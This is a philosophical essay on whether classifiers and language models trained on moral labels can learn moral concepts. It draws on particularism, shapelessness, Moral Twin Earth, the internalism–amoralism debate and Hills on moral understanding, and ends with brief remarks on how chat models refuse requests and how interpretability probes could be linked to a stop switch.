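Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith think that the possibility can be ruled out, because people do learn moral words. Their paper, *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, first appeared in 2000. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, examines it closely, and the reasoning comes to this:

1. People learn the word "right" from a finite number of examples.
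2. They can then apply it correctly to new cases.
3. The best explanation is that they have latched on to something that right acts have in common.
4. Moral words apply to acts because of what the acts are like in non-moral respects.
5. Therefore right acts have something non-moral in common.

The common feature may be enormously complex, and it may be disjunctive, like having F₁ or F₂ or F₃. Wittgenstein held that tennis, chess and other games have no single thing in common and only resemble one another in overlapping ways. Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that games at least share a disjunction of the features responsible for the resemblances.

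In their example of how descriptive information affects moral judgement, someone learns that an act broke a promise and judges it wrong. The person then learns that the act was necessary to save a life, and judges it right. On learning that many more people died because of the broken promise, the person returns to the first verdict. An annotator could include each of these facts in a labelled story, so a classifier would have the same information as the person.

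It is hard to deny that people learn moral terms from finitely many examples, but some philosophers have questioned whether they become competent with them. Tsu mentions experimental work that might suggest people have only a motley collection of dispositions to make incoherent moral judgements. He doesn't rest his case on this, and it would be odd for a critic of classifiers to do so, because if people are not competent with "wrong", a classifier that matches them lacks nothing they have.

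Tsu mainly objects to the inference from people's competence with a term to a feature common to everything it applies to. One objection comes from Jay Garfield, who argues that human beings could learn a common feature only if it were fairly short and clear. Nobody has identified such a feature even for "game", let alone for "right". Jackson, Pettit and Smith can answer that people often learn patterns they cannot state, but Tsu thinks they would then have to explain how anyone learns such a pattern.

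Training could fit a credit-scoring neural network like SmartCredit to a pattern that nobody could write down. This shows that a learnable pattern need not be short, though it doesn't show that right acts have a pattern.

Two other objections rest on different explanations of competence. Eleanor Rosch's experiments suggest that people learn the features of typical examples instead of features that every example shares. Her subjects identified robins as birds more quickly than they identified penguins as birds, which is hard to explain if they were checking for the same feature each time. John Horty's work on default reasoning suggests that competence consists in knowing rules of thumb and when to give them up. Someone who is told that Tweety is a bird infers that Tweety flies, but withdraws the inference after learning that Tweety is a penguin.

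Both explanations may well be better accounts of how people think, but neither removes the pattern. If animals count as birds when they are similar enough to typical birds, then all birds have that similarity in common. The promise example can be written as a set of defaults: breaking a promise is wrong unless it saves a life, but it is still wrong if it costs more lives than it saves. Tsu objects that a common feature with exceptions is not really common. That is true of promise-breaking itself, but a complete list of defaults and exceptions would still separate wrong acts from the rest.

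McDowell's own explanation is that wrong acts may have nothing in common except the way people respond to them, and that people respond alike because they share what Wittgenstein called a form of life. Tsu gives the example of a grown man who puts on colourful clothes and dances for his elderly parents. In China, Tsu says, people would see this as an act of filial piety. A visitor could watch several such dances, notice everything they have in common, and still not know why people call them pious or which other acts count as pious.

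This explains the visitor's difficulty well, but it does not show that a learner would have no regularity to find. A reader is a finite creature with a finite upbringing. If the reader reliably gives the same verdict on the same story, some finite process leads from the words to the verdict, and a complicated enough program could in principle reproduce it. That process might depend at every step on the reader's concerns about parents and respect. The stories would then form a group only because of their effect on readers like this one, as McDowell thinks, but a regularity would still connect stories with labels.

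A program that learned in this way would learn a pattern in people's verdicts. Väyrynen points out that members of a community can be mistaken about what their own words apply to. Jackson, Pettit and Smith assume that people apply "right" correctly, so their argument gives no reason to expect a pattern in the cases where people go wrong.

### A mess, or only a long list

Jackson, Pettit and Smith also argue from the premise that words apply to things because of how those things are. For example, people who defend abortion have to explain why they oppose infanticide, and people who oppose contraception as unnatural have to explain why they don't object to spectacles. If right acts had no natural feature in common, they say, it would be incredible that we apply one word to them consistently.

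Tsu replies with the example of jade. The minerals jadeite and nephrite differ in structure and composition, yet people consistently call both of them jade. Tsu considers it trivial that all jade shares the property of being jadeite or nephrite. Stealing and killing likewise share the property of being either stealing or killing, and someone who doubts that there are moral principles can accept that. Tsu also argues that whether jadeite and nephrite count as similar depends on the measure of similarity, and that Jackson, Pettit and Smith have not supplied one.

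Tsu is right that a list of this kind would not satisfy someone looking for moral principles, but a classifier doesn't need principles. The difficulty for a learner depends on how long the list is. Jade, for example, is easy to learn from labels because a few examples of each of its two minerals are enough.

Suppose wrong acts fall into 1,000 unrelated, equally common kinds (the numbers here are invented), and a learner recognises a kind only after seeing one labelled example of it. After 1,000 examples of wrong acts, it would miss about 37 per cent of new ones. After 5,000, it would miss less than 1 per cent. With a million kinds, it would miss 99 per cent even after 10,000 examples.

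This is why a particularist might insist that the list never ends. In a passage that Väyrynen quotes, Simon Kirchin considers whether it is kind to share chocolate with a child who desperately wants it. Refusing might be cruel, but it might be kind if her teeth are at risk, and sharing might be kinder after all if someone has just hurt her feelings. Kirchin suggests that such variations can continue indefinitely. Perhaps they can, but each concerns something that is good or bad for the child, and a learner that had learned this from earlier cases would not need a separate example of each.

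The measure of similarity is a more serious problem. Goodman's grue and the proxy features in labelled stories already showed that a learner's sense of which cases are alike determines how it classifies new ones. If people group acts by a measure that comes from their own concerns, a learner with a different measure could receive the same labels and still classify new acts differently.

### Reasons that change sides

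Moral particularism is the view that morality does not depend on general principles. Jonathan Dancy has defended an especially radical version, and his main argument for it is based on what he calls holism about reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives an example in which a remark's humor may be a reason to make it, a reason not to make it, or no reason at all, depending on the situation. Other facts can cancel a reason, strengthen or weaken it, or make it possible for something to be a reason.

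Another of Dancy's examples, which Nate Jackson (2016), in *Moral Particularism and the Role of Imaginary Cases*, describes, is a borrowed book. Normally the fact that you borrowed a book is a reason to return it, but this may change when you discover that the lender had stolen it. Suppose annotators label four stories:

| | The lender owned the book | The lender had stolen the book |
|---|---|---|
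| The borrower returns it to the lender | right | wrong |
| The borrower does not return it to the lender | wrong | right |

A classifier that gives each fact a fixed weight cannot learn these labels. Let the weights towards "right" be r for returning the book, k for not returning it, o for a lender who owned it and s for one who had stolen it. The two right acts score r + o and k + s, and the two wrong acts score r + s and k + o. Both pairs add up to the same total, so the right acts cannot both score above a cut-off while the wrong acts both score below it. A small neural network with a hidden layer can learn the labels easily, because its hidden units can respond to combinations of facts.

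If holism is true, moral classifiers must do more than add up fixed weights. But the table still has a pattern that anyone can state. Several philosophers have made the general point against Dancy that a consideration may count for an act in one situation and against it in another, and still do so according to rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge go further. They argue that nobody could be reliably good at moral judgement unless only a finite number of considerations could serve as reasons, and only a finite number of others could enable or defeat those reasons in regular ways. Critics reply that McKeever and Ridge overestimate how reliable anyone's moral judgement is, and that even a wise person's skill may fail in utterly novel circumstances.

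Particularists also have a strict idea of what a principle is. Both sides accept that if supervenience holds, some true generalisations connect complete descriptions of situations with moral verdicts. They agree that these generalisations aren't moral principles, because they contain a lot of irrelevant detail and explain nothing. So a particularist can deny that there are any moral principles and still accept that verdicts are regular enough to predict.

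### Guarini's networks

Dancy suggested that neural networks might help to explain how people could classify situations without principles. The philosopher Marcello Guarini took up this suggestion in an early experiment published in 2006. The inputs were short descriptions of cases in which one person killed another or let them die, with facts such as the motive or the consequences, and the labels were "acceptable" and "unacceptable". Guarini concluded that some non-trivial classification might be possible without the explicit use of moral principles, but that principles best explain how people reclassify cases when they change their minds.

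Guarini's later paper, *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, also presents simple recurrent networks that classify moral cases. These networks take in a description piece by piece and carry some information forward, so a motive that comes late in the description can change the effect of what came before. Guarini uses them to raise doubts about Dancy's suggestion, and asks whether classification depends on surveyable standards (those of limited length and complexity). People who argue by analogy treat cases as more or less similar in several respects. Guarini regards surveyable standards, such as the idea that self-defence counts in favour of an act, as attempts to state those respects. He doubts that Dancy's particularism can account for differences of degree.

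It is difficult to see how a network's success could support Dancy in any case. Nobody gives the network a principle, but its trained weights determine exactly which descriptions it will call acceptable. If it classified a wide range of new cases correctly, this would suggest that there was a pattern and that a machine could find it without anyone stating it. The network also does not show what an outsider could learn from bare descriptions, because the person who wrote the cases had already decided to mention motives and consequences and to leave out details such as the colour of someone's coat.

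Later researchers trained far larger models on moral labels, with input in ordinary language.

### Irreducibly thick concepts

Roberts works out what someone must believe to hold that thick concepts are irreducibly thick, meaning that they do not divide into a description and a thin evaluation such as "good". One such belief is full shapelessness, on which it is impossible, not just very difficult, for an outsider to detect a non-evaluative pattern in tactful acts, because there is none. Another is that calling an act tactful evaluates it, whether or not the speaker thinks that tact is good in this case.

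Tact illustrates the irreducible view. Someone can be tactful by slipping out of a conversation unnoticed, or by staying in it and drawing attention to themselves. Interrupting is usually impolite, but it can be tactful if it stops the speaker from making an embarrassing mistake. On this view, people can decide which features make an act tactful only by evaluating one case at a time.

Roberts infers from this that, to guarantee the same verdict on two acts, one might have to take into account the non-evaluative features of the whole world. Two acts could be alike in all their own non-evaluative features, yet only one of them be tactful, because their surroundings differ. If the concept is shapeless, nobody can say in advance how far the relevant surroundings extend.

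A labelled story describes only a tiny part of the world. If Roberts's consequence holds, two copies of the same story could describe acts that deserve different labels. A classifier would have to give both copies the same label, so it would get one wrong however much it was trained. However, annotators also have only the story. They fill in what it leaves out by assuming that the situation is normal, and if they tend to make the same assumptions, their labels will be more regular than the facts about which acts are tactful.

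Roberts says that neither side has a conclusive argument, and does not claim to have shown that thick concepts are shapeless. The examples of tact are suggestive, but sparing people embarrassment is a fairly obvious theme in them. A defender of the irreducible view can reply that "embarrassment" is itself evaluative, or that some tactful acts spare nobody anything. Counting more words as evaluative makes shapelessness easier to defend but less relevant to a language model, whose input includes those words.

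### Whether moral words are special

Väyrynen argues that shapelessness, if it is real, has little to do with evaluation. The usual evidence for it is that evaluative words "outrun" non-evaluative description. Someone who doesn't understand cruelty can't use the non-evaluative features of past cruel acts to pick out the next one, no matter how many they have examined. But many other words seem to outrun descriptions that avoid them. Philosophers have notoriously struggled to define even "horse" and "red" in other terms. It seems just as hard to say what painful things have in common without relying on an understanding of "painful", which Väyrynen does not consider an evaluative word.

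Biology provides a less familiar example. Removing a gene may not affect how an animal develops, because other genes do the same job, but removing a particular group of cells may badly disrupt development. Biologists can therefore classify the parts of an organism by their structure and role in development, even if the classification doesn't correspond neatly to anything at the level of genes and molecules.

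Image classifiers learn "horse" and "red" well from examples, although both words outrun any available definition. So philosophers' failure to define "cruel" does not by itself show that a classifier will fail to learn it. The comparison is limited, though, because horses resemble one another in many respects at once. "Painful" may be a closer match for "cruel", because very different injuries and illnesses can be painful. But people learn "painful" with the help of their own pains, so their success is poor evidence that a system with no pains or concerns could learn either word.

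Väyrynen also argues that a term is not shapeless merely because the pattern its instances share is too complex for language or thought, or because that pattern is not part of the term's meaning. A very complex shape is still a shape, and people understood the word "water" long before anyone discovered that water is H₂O. Similarly, all cruel acts might share a descriptive feature that no competent speaker has suspected, and a classifier could conceivably be the first to find it.

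Some apparent shapelessness may be due to context. A redwood and a bumblebee can both be old at very different ages, because the standard for "old" changes with the topic. Once the context sets a standard, the things that count as old have something in common. Väyrynen thinks many evaluative words work like this. Suppose being selfish means preferring your own happiness to the greater happiness of others, and the context settles how much greater it has to be. Then all selfish acts in that context exceed the same threshold, and someone could understand the threshold without having the concept of selfishness.

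Labelled examples may hide such a pattern. If some annotators apply the standards of close friends and others apply those of business partners, their combined labels for "selfish" may look arbitrary. A developer could reduce the problem by telling annotators which standard to use or by including the context in each story. This will work better for "selfish" than for "morally good", because moral goodness depends on several considerations, and people who agree on the context may still disagree about how to weigh them.

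### How far one verdict helps with the next

A pattern can exist and still be of limited help to a learner. In *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, Matthieu Queloz (2025) questions whether language models can use what they have learned to fill gaps and correct errors in their training data. This works when truths are systematic, meaning consistent with one another and linked by inference. If one text says a bridge opened in 1937 and another describes someone driving across it in 1930, at least one is mistaken, and other facts about the bridge may show which.

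Queloz argues that normative truths are much less systematic. Values such as honesty, loyalty and fairness can conflict, and someone who knows how to resolve a conflict in one case may not know how to resolve it in another. The less systematic these truths are, the less a model has to go on when its training text omits a moral question or gets it wrong, and the less reason people have to let it deliberate for them.

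This is a matter of degree, unlike shapelessness. From the verdict that it was wrong to betray one friend for money, we can surely learn something about the next such case, though perhaps not much about whether to report a friend's crime. People have to fill the same gaps, but they can sometimes settle a conflict by deciding what matters more to them, which does not depend on systematic truths. A model that only predicts such decisions can only guess at the ones people have not yet made.

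### What would stop a learner

If there were no pattern at all in how a moral word applies, no one could learn it from examples, whether labelled stories or a parent's scolding. People would have to recognise wrongness in each new case without relying on earlier ones. People who grew up together often agree about stories none of them has heard before, which is good evidence against this. Some moral truths may still follow no pattern that a finite mind could learn, but annotators would be unreliable about those truths too, so a machine couldn't learn them from the annotators' labels.

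A system can learn a pattern even if no one can state it briefly, and the lack of a brief statement is a reason to train a classifier instead of writing rules by hand. But on Marty and colleagues' account of how networks trade the length of a rule against its mistakes, the longer the right rule is, the more examples a network needs before it learns that rule instead of a short proxy. Success is also harder to confirm, because nobody can compare the network's rule with a correct statement of the pattern.

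The claim that only someone with evaluative interests can see the pattern is more plausible, and what follows from it depends on what it takes to have such interests. A small classifier trained from scratch has none. It starts by comparing texts by their words, so an affectionate insult between friends counts as similar to a cruel one. With enough labels it might still learn the difference, but nothing in its design would favour the right way of extending those labels to new cases over many wrong ones.

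A model pretrained on human writing is less of an outsider, because people write constantly about what hurts, shames and pleases them. It might resemble an atheist who does not object to blasphemy but understands why believers do, and so can tell which new cases they will call blasphemous. McDowell's argument does not rule out such a person, because his outsider cannot even imagine the insiders' concerns. If imagining those concerns, or having some substitute for imagining them, is enough to see the pattern, such a model might need only a few labels.

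Most people would agree that an atheist can have the concept of blasphemy. It is less clear whether someone who stood in the same relation to all of morality would have moral concepts. This person could predict which acts others would call wrong, but would never treat an act's being wrong as a reason not to do it.

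## The practical role of normative terms

Suppose a classifier labels all wrong acts, and only those, "wrong" in every possible case, including cases that annotators would misjudge. No real system comes close to this, but the supposition sets aside worries about proxies, mistaken labels and missing patterns. One can then ask whether the classifier still lacks anything that a person with the concept *wrong* has.

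Eklund's *Normative Concepts* gives an example which suggests that whether a word is normative depends on its practical role. Martians notice that people use the word "right" and, out of purely clinical interest, introduce their own word, "thgir", for whatever property "right" stands for. They never recommend an act because it is thgir, and they may have no way of evaluating anything. "Thgir" applies to exactly the same acts as "right", but it seems no more normative than "loud". "Thgir" may be a special case because it picks out right acts only by way of the human word, but a classifier trained to reproduce a human label depends on human usage in much the same way.

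Sinclair (2017), in *Conceptual Role Semantics and the Reference of Moral Concepts*, describes the practical role that such a word lacks, which is a connection with deciding, wanting and blaming. A rational person who hears that an act is unpleasant can always answer "So what?", but it is much harder to say this after accepting that an act is wrong. Many philosophers think that this practical role is part of what "wrong" means.

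### The missionary and Moral Twin Earth

R. M. Hare argued in *The Language of Morals* (1952) that people can share a moral word because it has the same practical role for them, even when they apply it to very different things. He imagined a missionary who lands on an island of cannibals with a grammar book that translates "good" as the islanders' most general word of praise. The missionary uses the word for people who are meek and gentle and don't collect scalps, while the islanders use it for people who are bold and burly and collect more scalps than average. The islanders find the missionary's choices odd but understand them, because they know the missionary is praising those people. If the word had meant "collects many scalps", the missionary would just have been mistaken about who had collected them.

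Merli (2002) explains in *Return to Moral Twin Earth* that Hare's argument relies on the idea that people who mean different things by their words are talking past each other, so a real disagreement requires a shared meaning. Hare therefore separated the meaning of "good" from the criteria people use to apply it. According to Moral Apologetics' *John Hare’s God’s Command, 4.3, Prescriptivism*, he cared about this because he wanted different cultures and generations to be able to discuss morality with one another.

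Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons developed a similar argument in the early 1990s against philosophers who thought moral words work like "water". On that view, "right" refers to whatever natural property regulates people's use of the word, whether or not they can say what the property is. Sayre-McCord (1997) retells their thought experiment in *'Good' On Twin Earth*. Suppose the use of "right" is regulated on Earth by how much pleasure an act produces overall, and on Moral Twin Earth by whether an act conforms to certain socially accepted rules. People on both planets use the word to recommend acts and to direct praise and blame.

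Suppose a lie breaks one of the accepted rules but makes everyone happier. People on Earth would call it right, and people on Moral Twin Earth would call it wrong. If "right" refers to whatever regulates its use, both groups are correct, and they disagree no more than Putnam and his duplicate disagree about elms. Horgan and Timmons think this result is clearly wrong. The two groups seem to disagree about the lie, which suggests that they mean the same thing by "right", and what they share is the word's role in guiding action.

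A version of this case could use two classifiers, one trained by annotators who judge acts by how happy they make people, and the other by annotators who judge acts by accepted rules. If the classifiers label the lie differently, the two groups of annotators disagree, but it is less clear that the classifiers do. If neither output affects what anyone does, the classifiers are measuring different properties and using the same word for both.

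Sayre-McCord agrees that people on the two planets may well mean the same thing, but explains this differently. Chemistry settles whether two samples are the same kind of liquid, and moral theory settles whether two things are of the same moral kind. If good things regulate the use of "good" on Moral Twin Earth, then people there are talking about goodness, even if their good things have little else in common with ours. To show that practical role is not enough, Sayre-McCord imagines a community whose word "justice" guides its members' actions but applies strictly to whatever conforms to their social rules, none of which is even approximately just. We would disagree with these people about what to do, but translating their word as "justice" would be a mistake, because they are talking about what their society approves of.

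This is a good objection to the idea that only practical role matters. It also complicates Hare's story, since the translation may depend on whether the islanders are responding to something good, such as courage, when they praise people with many scalps. But it does not show that a practical role is unnecessary. A community that tracked justice perfectly but had no interest in acting on it would be like the Martians. A content filter may have the opposite defect. Its verdicts decide which posts appear, but if its labels came from a bad company rulebook, it is like the community with unjust rules.

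### Amoralists

Motivational internalism is the view that a sincere moral judgement necessarily brings some motivation to act on it. In *Motivational Internalism and the Challenge of Amoralism*, Bromwich illustrates its appeal with a friend who cannot decide whether to vote. Just before the polls close, you convince him that he morally ought to, and he says he is going home to bed. When you ask about voting, he says he knows he ought to but doesn't see why that should motivate him. Most people would doubt that he was really convinced. Externalists deny that the connection is necessary. They can accept that most people care about doing what is right, but they regard this as a fact about people, not about moral concepts.

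The philosopher David Brink defends externalism by pointing to the amoralist, someone who makes genuine moral judgements and remains unmoved by them. An amoralist might judge it right to give old clothes to charity but have no inclination to do so. If such a person is possible, internalism is false. Bromwich describes some everyday candidates, including a bully who accepts that he shouldn't taunt his classmate, and a mother with postpartum depression who firmly believes it is wrong to neglect her baby but cannot bring herself to feed the baby regularly. The bully is not a clear counterexample, because internalism requires only some motivation and he may have a little that he ignores, but the mother's case is harder for internalists to explain.

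Hare answered that amoralists use moral words in "inverted commas". When they call an act wrong, they mean only that it is the sort of act other people call wrong. This account fits a classifier trained to predict what annotators will say, but it does not fit every amoralist. Suppose a campaigner against eating meat becomes so depressed that she no longer cares what anyone eats. She still thinks that most people are mistaken about meat, so her judgement cannot just be about what most people say. Hare's account also does not fit the imagined perfect classifier, which is right even where annotators are wrong.

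In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith, one of the three philosophers who argued that right acts must share a pattern, allowed for people like the campaigner. *The Refined Moral Problem* (Smith 2023) restates his claim that someone who judges it right to do something is motivated to do it, other things being equal. Other things are not equal when someone is depressed, so a depressed person can make the judgement without being motivated. Smith does not make the same allowance for amoralists, who he says at best try to make moral judgements but fail.

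Another way to allow for depression is to say that a moral judgement may fail to motivate on a particular occasion, but must be the kind of state whose purpose is to motivate. A fire alarm with a flat battery still has the purpose of warning people about fire, which a thermometer lacks. The campaigner's judgement would then be like the alarm, and the classifier's output like the thermometer.

Philosophers on both sides rely on their own sense of what is possible in these cases, so the psychologist and philosopher Shaun Nichols asked other people. He told 26 students about John, a psychopathic criminal who says he knows that hurting others is wrong but doesn't care, and 85 per cent answered that John really understands that it is wrong. Björnsson, Eriksson and colleagues (2014), in *Motivational internalism and folk intuitions*, repeated the study word for word with 93 people online, and only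 48 per cent gave that answer. They also found the question flawed, because it leaves open whether John has a slight motivation not to hurt others, and because people who want to hold a murderer responsible may be too ready to say that he understands. After further studies with more detailed stories, they conclude that most people probably have an internalist conception of moral belief.

These results are about how people use words like "understands" and "believes", and people do not seem to use them uniformly. In 1994, Smith thought philosophers with rival analyses must be wrong about their own moral concepts. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), Smith drops this view and allows that ordinary moral thinking may be more diverse. If it is, an unmoved system might have the concept some people express with "wrong" but not the concept others express with it.

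### A blind person's colour words

Smith also compared the amoralist with someone who has been blind from birth but can apply colour words reliably. A machine attached to her since birth lets her feel, through her skin, how the surfaces around her reflect light. She calls tomatoes red and lawns green as reliably as sighted people do, and because of the same properties of those objects. Some philosophers would say that she has mastered colour words, while others would say that this requires the ability to see colours. Smith argues that her reliability cannot settle the dispute, because both sides already accept it. In the same way, an externalist cannot show that amoralists have moral concepts by pointing out how accurately they apply moral words.

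This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a perfect score would be enough. The imagined classifier is like the blind woman's machine with no woman using it. But the comparison is a weaker reason to deny that the woman has the concept *red*. Butlin saw no good reason to deny that Helen Keller understood colour words, and Keller had no such machine. Jaffro (2015), in *Are moral reasons response-dependent?*, also doubts that the moral and colour cases are alike, because responding to what seems morally required is not a response in the sense that seeing a colour is. A person with normal sight who looks at a tomato simply sees red, but someone who learns of a theft may have to think about what to do.

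Bromwich gives a different argument that someone can apply a concept to the right things without understanding it. Albert, a character borrowed from Burge, can pick out sofas as well as anyone. But he has come to believe that they are works of art or religious objects, that most would collapse under a person's weight, and that people's memories of sitting on them are largely a delusion. Bromwich concludes that Albert does not understand the concept *sofa*. The example does not concern morality, so internalists can use it without assuming that they are right about moral judgement.

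The example shows that someone can sort accurately without full understanding, but it may not show that they can do so without having the concept. Burge's patient has the concept *arthritis* despite misunderstanding it. By the same reasoning, Albert has the concept *sofa*, since he could not have strange beliefs about sofas without it. An externalist could say that amoralists likewise have the concept *wrong* and lack something else.

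Externalists still have to explain what an unmoved person's moral belief consists in. James Lenman, in *The Externalist and the Amoralist* (1999), objects that if someone believes a thing is good but couldn't care less about it, it is a mystery how they differ from someone who lacks the belief. Externalists have a fairly good answer for a human amoralist, whose belief may show in their arguments, in what they expect others to resent, and in their recognition of a bad excuse. The objection is much more serious for a classifier whose only response to a wrong act is to print a label.

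### Rules that lead from judging to planning

The possession conditions that Peacocke proposed for *and* consist of steps from beliefs to other beliefs. Philosophers who apply the same approach to moral words add steps that lead to plans, preferences or intentions. Chrisman, in *Conceptual Role Accounts of Meaning in Metaethics*, sketches the sort of steps that Simon Blackburn might include for *wrong*:

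judging that an act causes needless suffering → judging it wrong

judging an act right → denying that it is wrong

judging an act wrong → intending to avoid it

judging an act wrong → preferring that other people avoid it too

Training on labelled stories teaches a system to go from a description to a verdict, like the first step in this list, but not from the verdict to an intention or a preference. Annotators may well have such intentions and preferences when they label a story "wrong", but the training procedure receives only the label.

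Chrisman distinguishes two ways to read the arrows. On a causal reading, someone who makes the judgement tends to act on it. On a normative reading, the judgement commits them to acting on it, whether or not they tend to. Ralph Wedgwood's account of "ought" in *The Nature of Normativity* (2007) is normative. Brown, in *Conceptual Role Expressivism and Defective Concepts*, sets out the rule, which in simplified form is:

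S accepts "p ought to be the case", as a judgement about what S is to do at time t → S includes p in an ideal plan for that time

Here the arrow means that the judgement rationally commits S to the plan. S's ideal plan is the one S would have if ignorance and uncertainty about what to do did not affect it. If Ann accepts that she ought to return a bicycle today, she is committed to planning to return it. If she plans to keep it anyway, she is being irrational, but she may still have the concept. Someone with no disposition to follow the rule does not have the concept.

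The rule is about a person's judgements of their own options at a particular time, but labelled stories are nearly always about what other people have done. Even labelling every such story correctly would not be direct evidence that a system could follow the rule.

The rule also fits "ought" better than "wrong". Eklund points out that someone can say they know they morally ought to do something and still ask whether they really ought to. Wedgwood's rule is about the second "ought", which settles what to do. An amoralist might follow the rule perfectly but never infer that they ought not to do an act from the fact that it is morally wrong. They would have the concept *ought*, but whether they also had the concept *wrong* would depend on whether that inference is part of the concept.

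Wedgwood thinks the rule also determines what "ought" refers to. Peacocke assigned to *and* whatever makes its inferences preserve truth. Plans are not true or false, so Wedgwood instead says that a plan can be correct, perhaps by being worth choosing. "Ought" then refers to the weakest property of p that makes it correct to include p in the ideal plan. If this works, a thinker can refer to what ought to be done just by connecting judgements with plans in the right way, without having to detect anything.

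Schroeter and Schroeter (2003), in *A slim semantics for thin moral terms?*, object that following this rule is not enough to make "ought" refer to a real property of acts. Someone could decide what they "ought" to do by tossing a coin and always plan accordingly. They would be following the rule, yet nothing in their use of the word would suggest that it refers to such a property. Requiring them to understand what makes a plan correct could avoid this problem, but the account would then assume the normative concepts it is meant to explain.

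Sinclair accepts the objection but draws a different conclusion from it. The connection with motivation explains why "wrong" has a practical role, and why people on Earth and Moral Twin Earth seem to disagree, since they have opposed attitudes to the same lie. But a rule that connects one mental state to another cannot by itself make a word refer to something in the world. If Wedgwood adds further facts to secure the reference, then two concepts with the same rule could refer differently, and the rule would no longer fully account for either concept. Sinclair therefore supports non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgements are motivating states like desires rather than beliefs about a moral reality.

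For a non-cognitivist, a classifier cannot have moral concepts, however accurate it is, because its output at best describes acts, and the purpose of moral judgement is not to describe acts. Wedgwood can at least say that a perfect classifier picks out the property to which "ought" or "wrong" refers, even though it lacks people's practical way of thinking about that property.

Eklund is inclined to think that a concept is normative because of its role in a thinker's psychology, but leaves open what that role is. It might involve motivation, or it might be a role in deliberation that does not guarantee motivation. On the second version, an amoralist who treats wrongness as relevant to a decision but does not care how the decision comes out could still have a normative concept. The Martians could not have one, because they never consider whether an act is thgir when deciding what to do.

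### Why a brute disposition may not be enough

If labels leave out the step from a verdict to a plan, a programmer could add it. But not every connection between a word and an attitude produces a concept. Brown adapts an example from James Dreier, in which anyone with the supposed concept *hiyo* follows these rules:

S wants to accost x → S accepts "x is hiyo"

S does not want to accost x → S rejects "x is hiyo"

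The rules for using "hiyo" are clear, but nobody knows what it would mean to think that if Bob is hiyo, then a dingo is near. A term's connection with wanting is not enough to let people use it in conditionals and arguments. Brown uses this to challenge non-cognitivists who explain moral concepts purely by their practical role, because they have to explain why *wrong* can be used in these ways if *hiyo* cannot. Perhaps "x is hiyo" just means "I want to accost x", which would make it an ordinary description of the speaker. Non-cognitivists cannot say the same about "wrong", because when one person calls an act wrong and another denies it, they are not merely describing themselves.

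A concept can also be usable in thought and have practical effects without being normative. Suppose that, after an accident, judging that something is purple makes Bob unwilling to touch it, guilty if he has touched it, and angry with anyone else who does. These reactions usually go with *wrong*, but Bob still means purple by "purple". He can see that a plum is purple, feel the reaction coming, and wonder why he should avoid plums, because he doesn't think that a thing's being purple justifies the reaction.

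It is difficult to say what would turn a reaction like Bob's into a moral judgement. More reactions of the same kind would not obviously help. People's ability to question their moral reactions seems to matter. Someone who has always condemned divorce can ask whether it is really wrong, and may stop condemning it as a result. A person can revise which acts they condemn or how they react and still be thinking about wrongness, so *wrong* is not equivalent to any fixed list of acts or set of reactions. A definition that required a thinker to ask what is "really wrong" would be circular, but it is still reasonable to look for this kind of questioning in a system.

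A chess program that never makes illegal moves shows the same problem in a machine. It labels each possible move "legal" or "illegal" and discards the illegal ones, so the labels always constrain what it does. Nobody takes this to show that it regards illegal moves as morally wrong. Eklund describes chess as a case of merely formal normativity, in which there is a standard of correct play, and contrasts it with the authoritative normativity of morality or of what one ought to do all things considered. Philosophers generally agree that there is a distinction, but Eklund finds the existing accounts of it unsatisfactory. A system could discard every option that gets a certain label whether the normativity involved was merely formal or authoritative.

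### Understanding why an act is wrong

A system, or a person, can also have the concept *wrong* without understanding why a particular act is wrong. Alison Hills, in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), gives the example of Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat but has realised that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a trustworthy friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and Eleanor believes her. If the friend is right, Eleanor may know that eating meat is wrong, but she has no idea why.

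Hills treats understanding why as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why eating meat is wrong can:

- follow another person's explanation of why it is wrong, and give one in their own words;
- draw the conclusion that it is wrong from the reasons that make it wrong, and give the right reasons when told the conclusion;
- do both of these things for similar cases, where the reasons and conclusions are slightly different.

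Eleanor has the concept, since otherwise she could not have believed her friend or wondered about the question. So a system's failure to explain its verdicts is not enough to show that it lacks the concept. Nichols asked a different question, which was whether John understands *that* hurting people is wrong. Someone might say yes while doubting that John could explain what is wrong with it.

A labelled example is like the friend's answer to Eleanor because it supplies a verdict without a reason. One such answer would not be enough, but successful training on thousands can enable a classifier to go from the facts of a new story to the right verdict. This resembles one of Hills's abilities, except that Hills requires the person to reach the conclusion because of the reasons that support it, and a classifier may rely on a proxy. The other abilities involve explanations, so a system that outputs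 only labels cannot display them.

None of the abilities Hills describes requires motivation. An amoralist who intends to keep the bicycle could be an excellent moral philosopher and explain exactly why keeping it would be wrong. Someone else may feel strongly that an act is wrong and refuse to do it, but be unable to give any reason. Testing a model's explanations would therefore not reveal whether its verdicts have a practical role, nor would observing its behaviour reveal whether it understands them.

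### What each view implies about machines

The word-counting classifier could never match the extension of "wrong", because it cannot tell who robbed whom. Even if a larger classifier trained from scratch did match it, the label would be the last thing that classifier computed. An internalist would say that it has no moral concept, because nothing in it could count as motivation. An externalist does not require motivation for having a moral concept, but may still require the concept to play some part in reasoning, and this classifier does not reason with its verdict. Only someone who thinks that having a concept is just sorting cases correctly should say that the classifier has the concept.

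Externalists and internalists disagree more clearly about the fine-tuned language model. Suppose it can explain its verdicts, revise them for good reasons, and use "wrong" in arguments, but nothing it does depends on whether an act is wrong. An externalist can grant that it has the concept *wrong*, as a clever amoralist does, but an internalist will deny this. More labelled examples would not narrow the disagreement, because both sides already agree about how well the model applies the word.

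A chat model does act in a limited way, since it can give advice or decline to help. If it declines to write a threatening letter, its verdict that the letter is wrong may be the cause, or it may have learned separately to refuse such requests. Researchers could investigate this by altering the internal state that carries the verdict, as they altered the Othello network's internal state, and checking whether the refusal changes.

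A probe has no practical role of its own, although it may help researchers find a state in the model that has one. Engineers could connect a probe to a switch that stops the model whenever the probe detects wrongdoing. The combined system would avoid some wrong acts, but the switch would not give the model a motive to avoid them.

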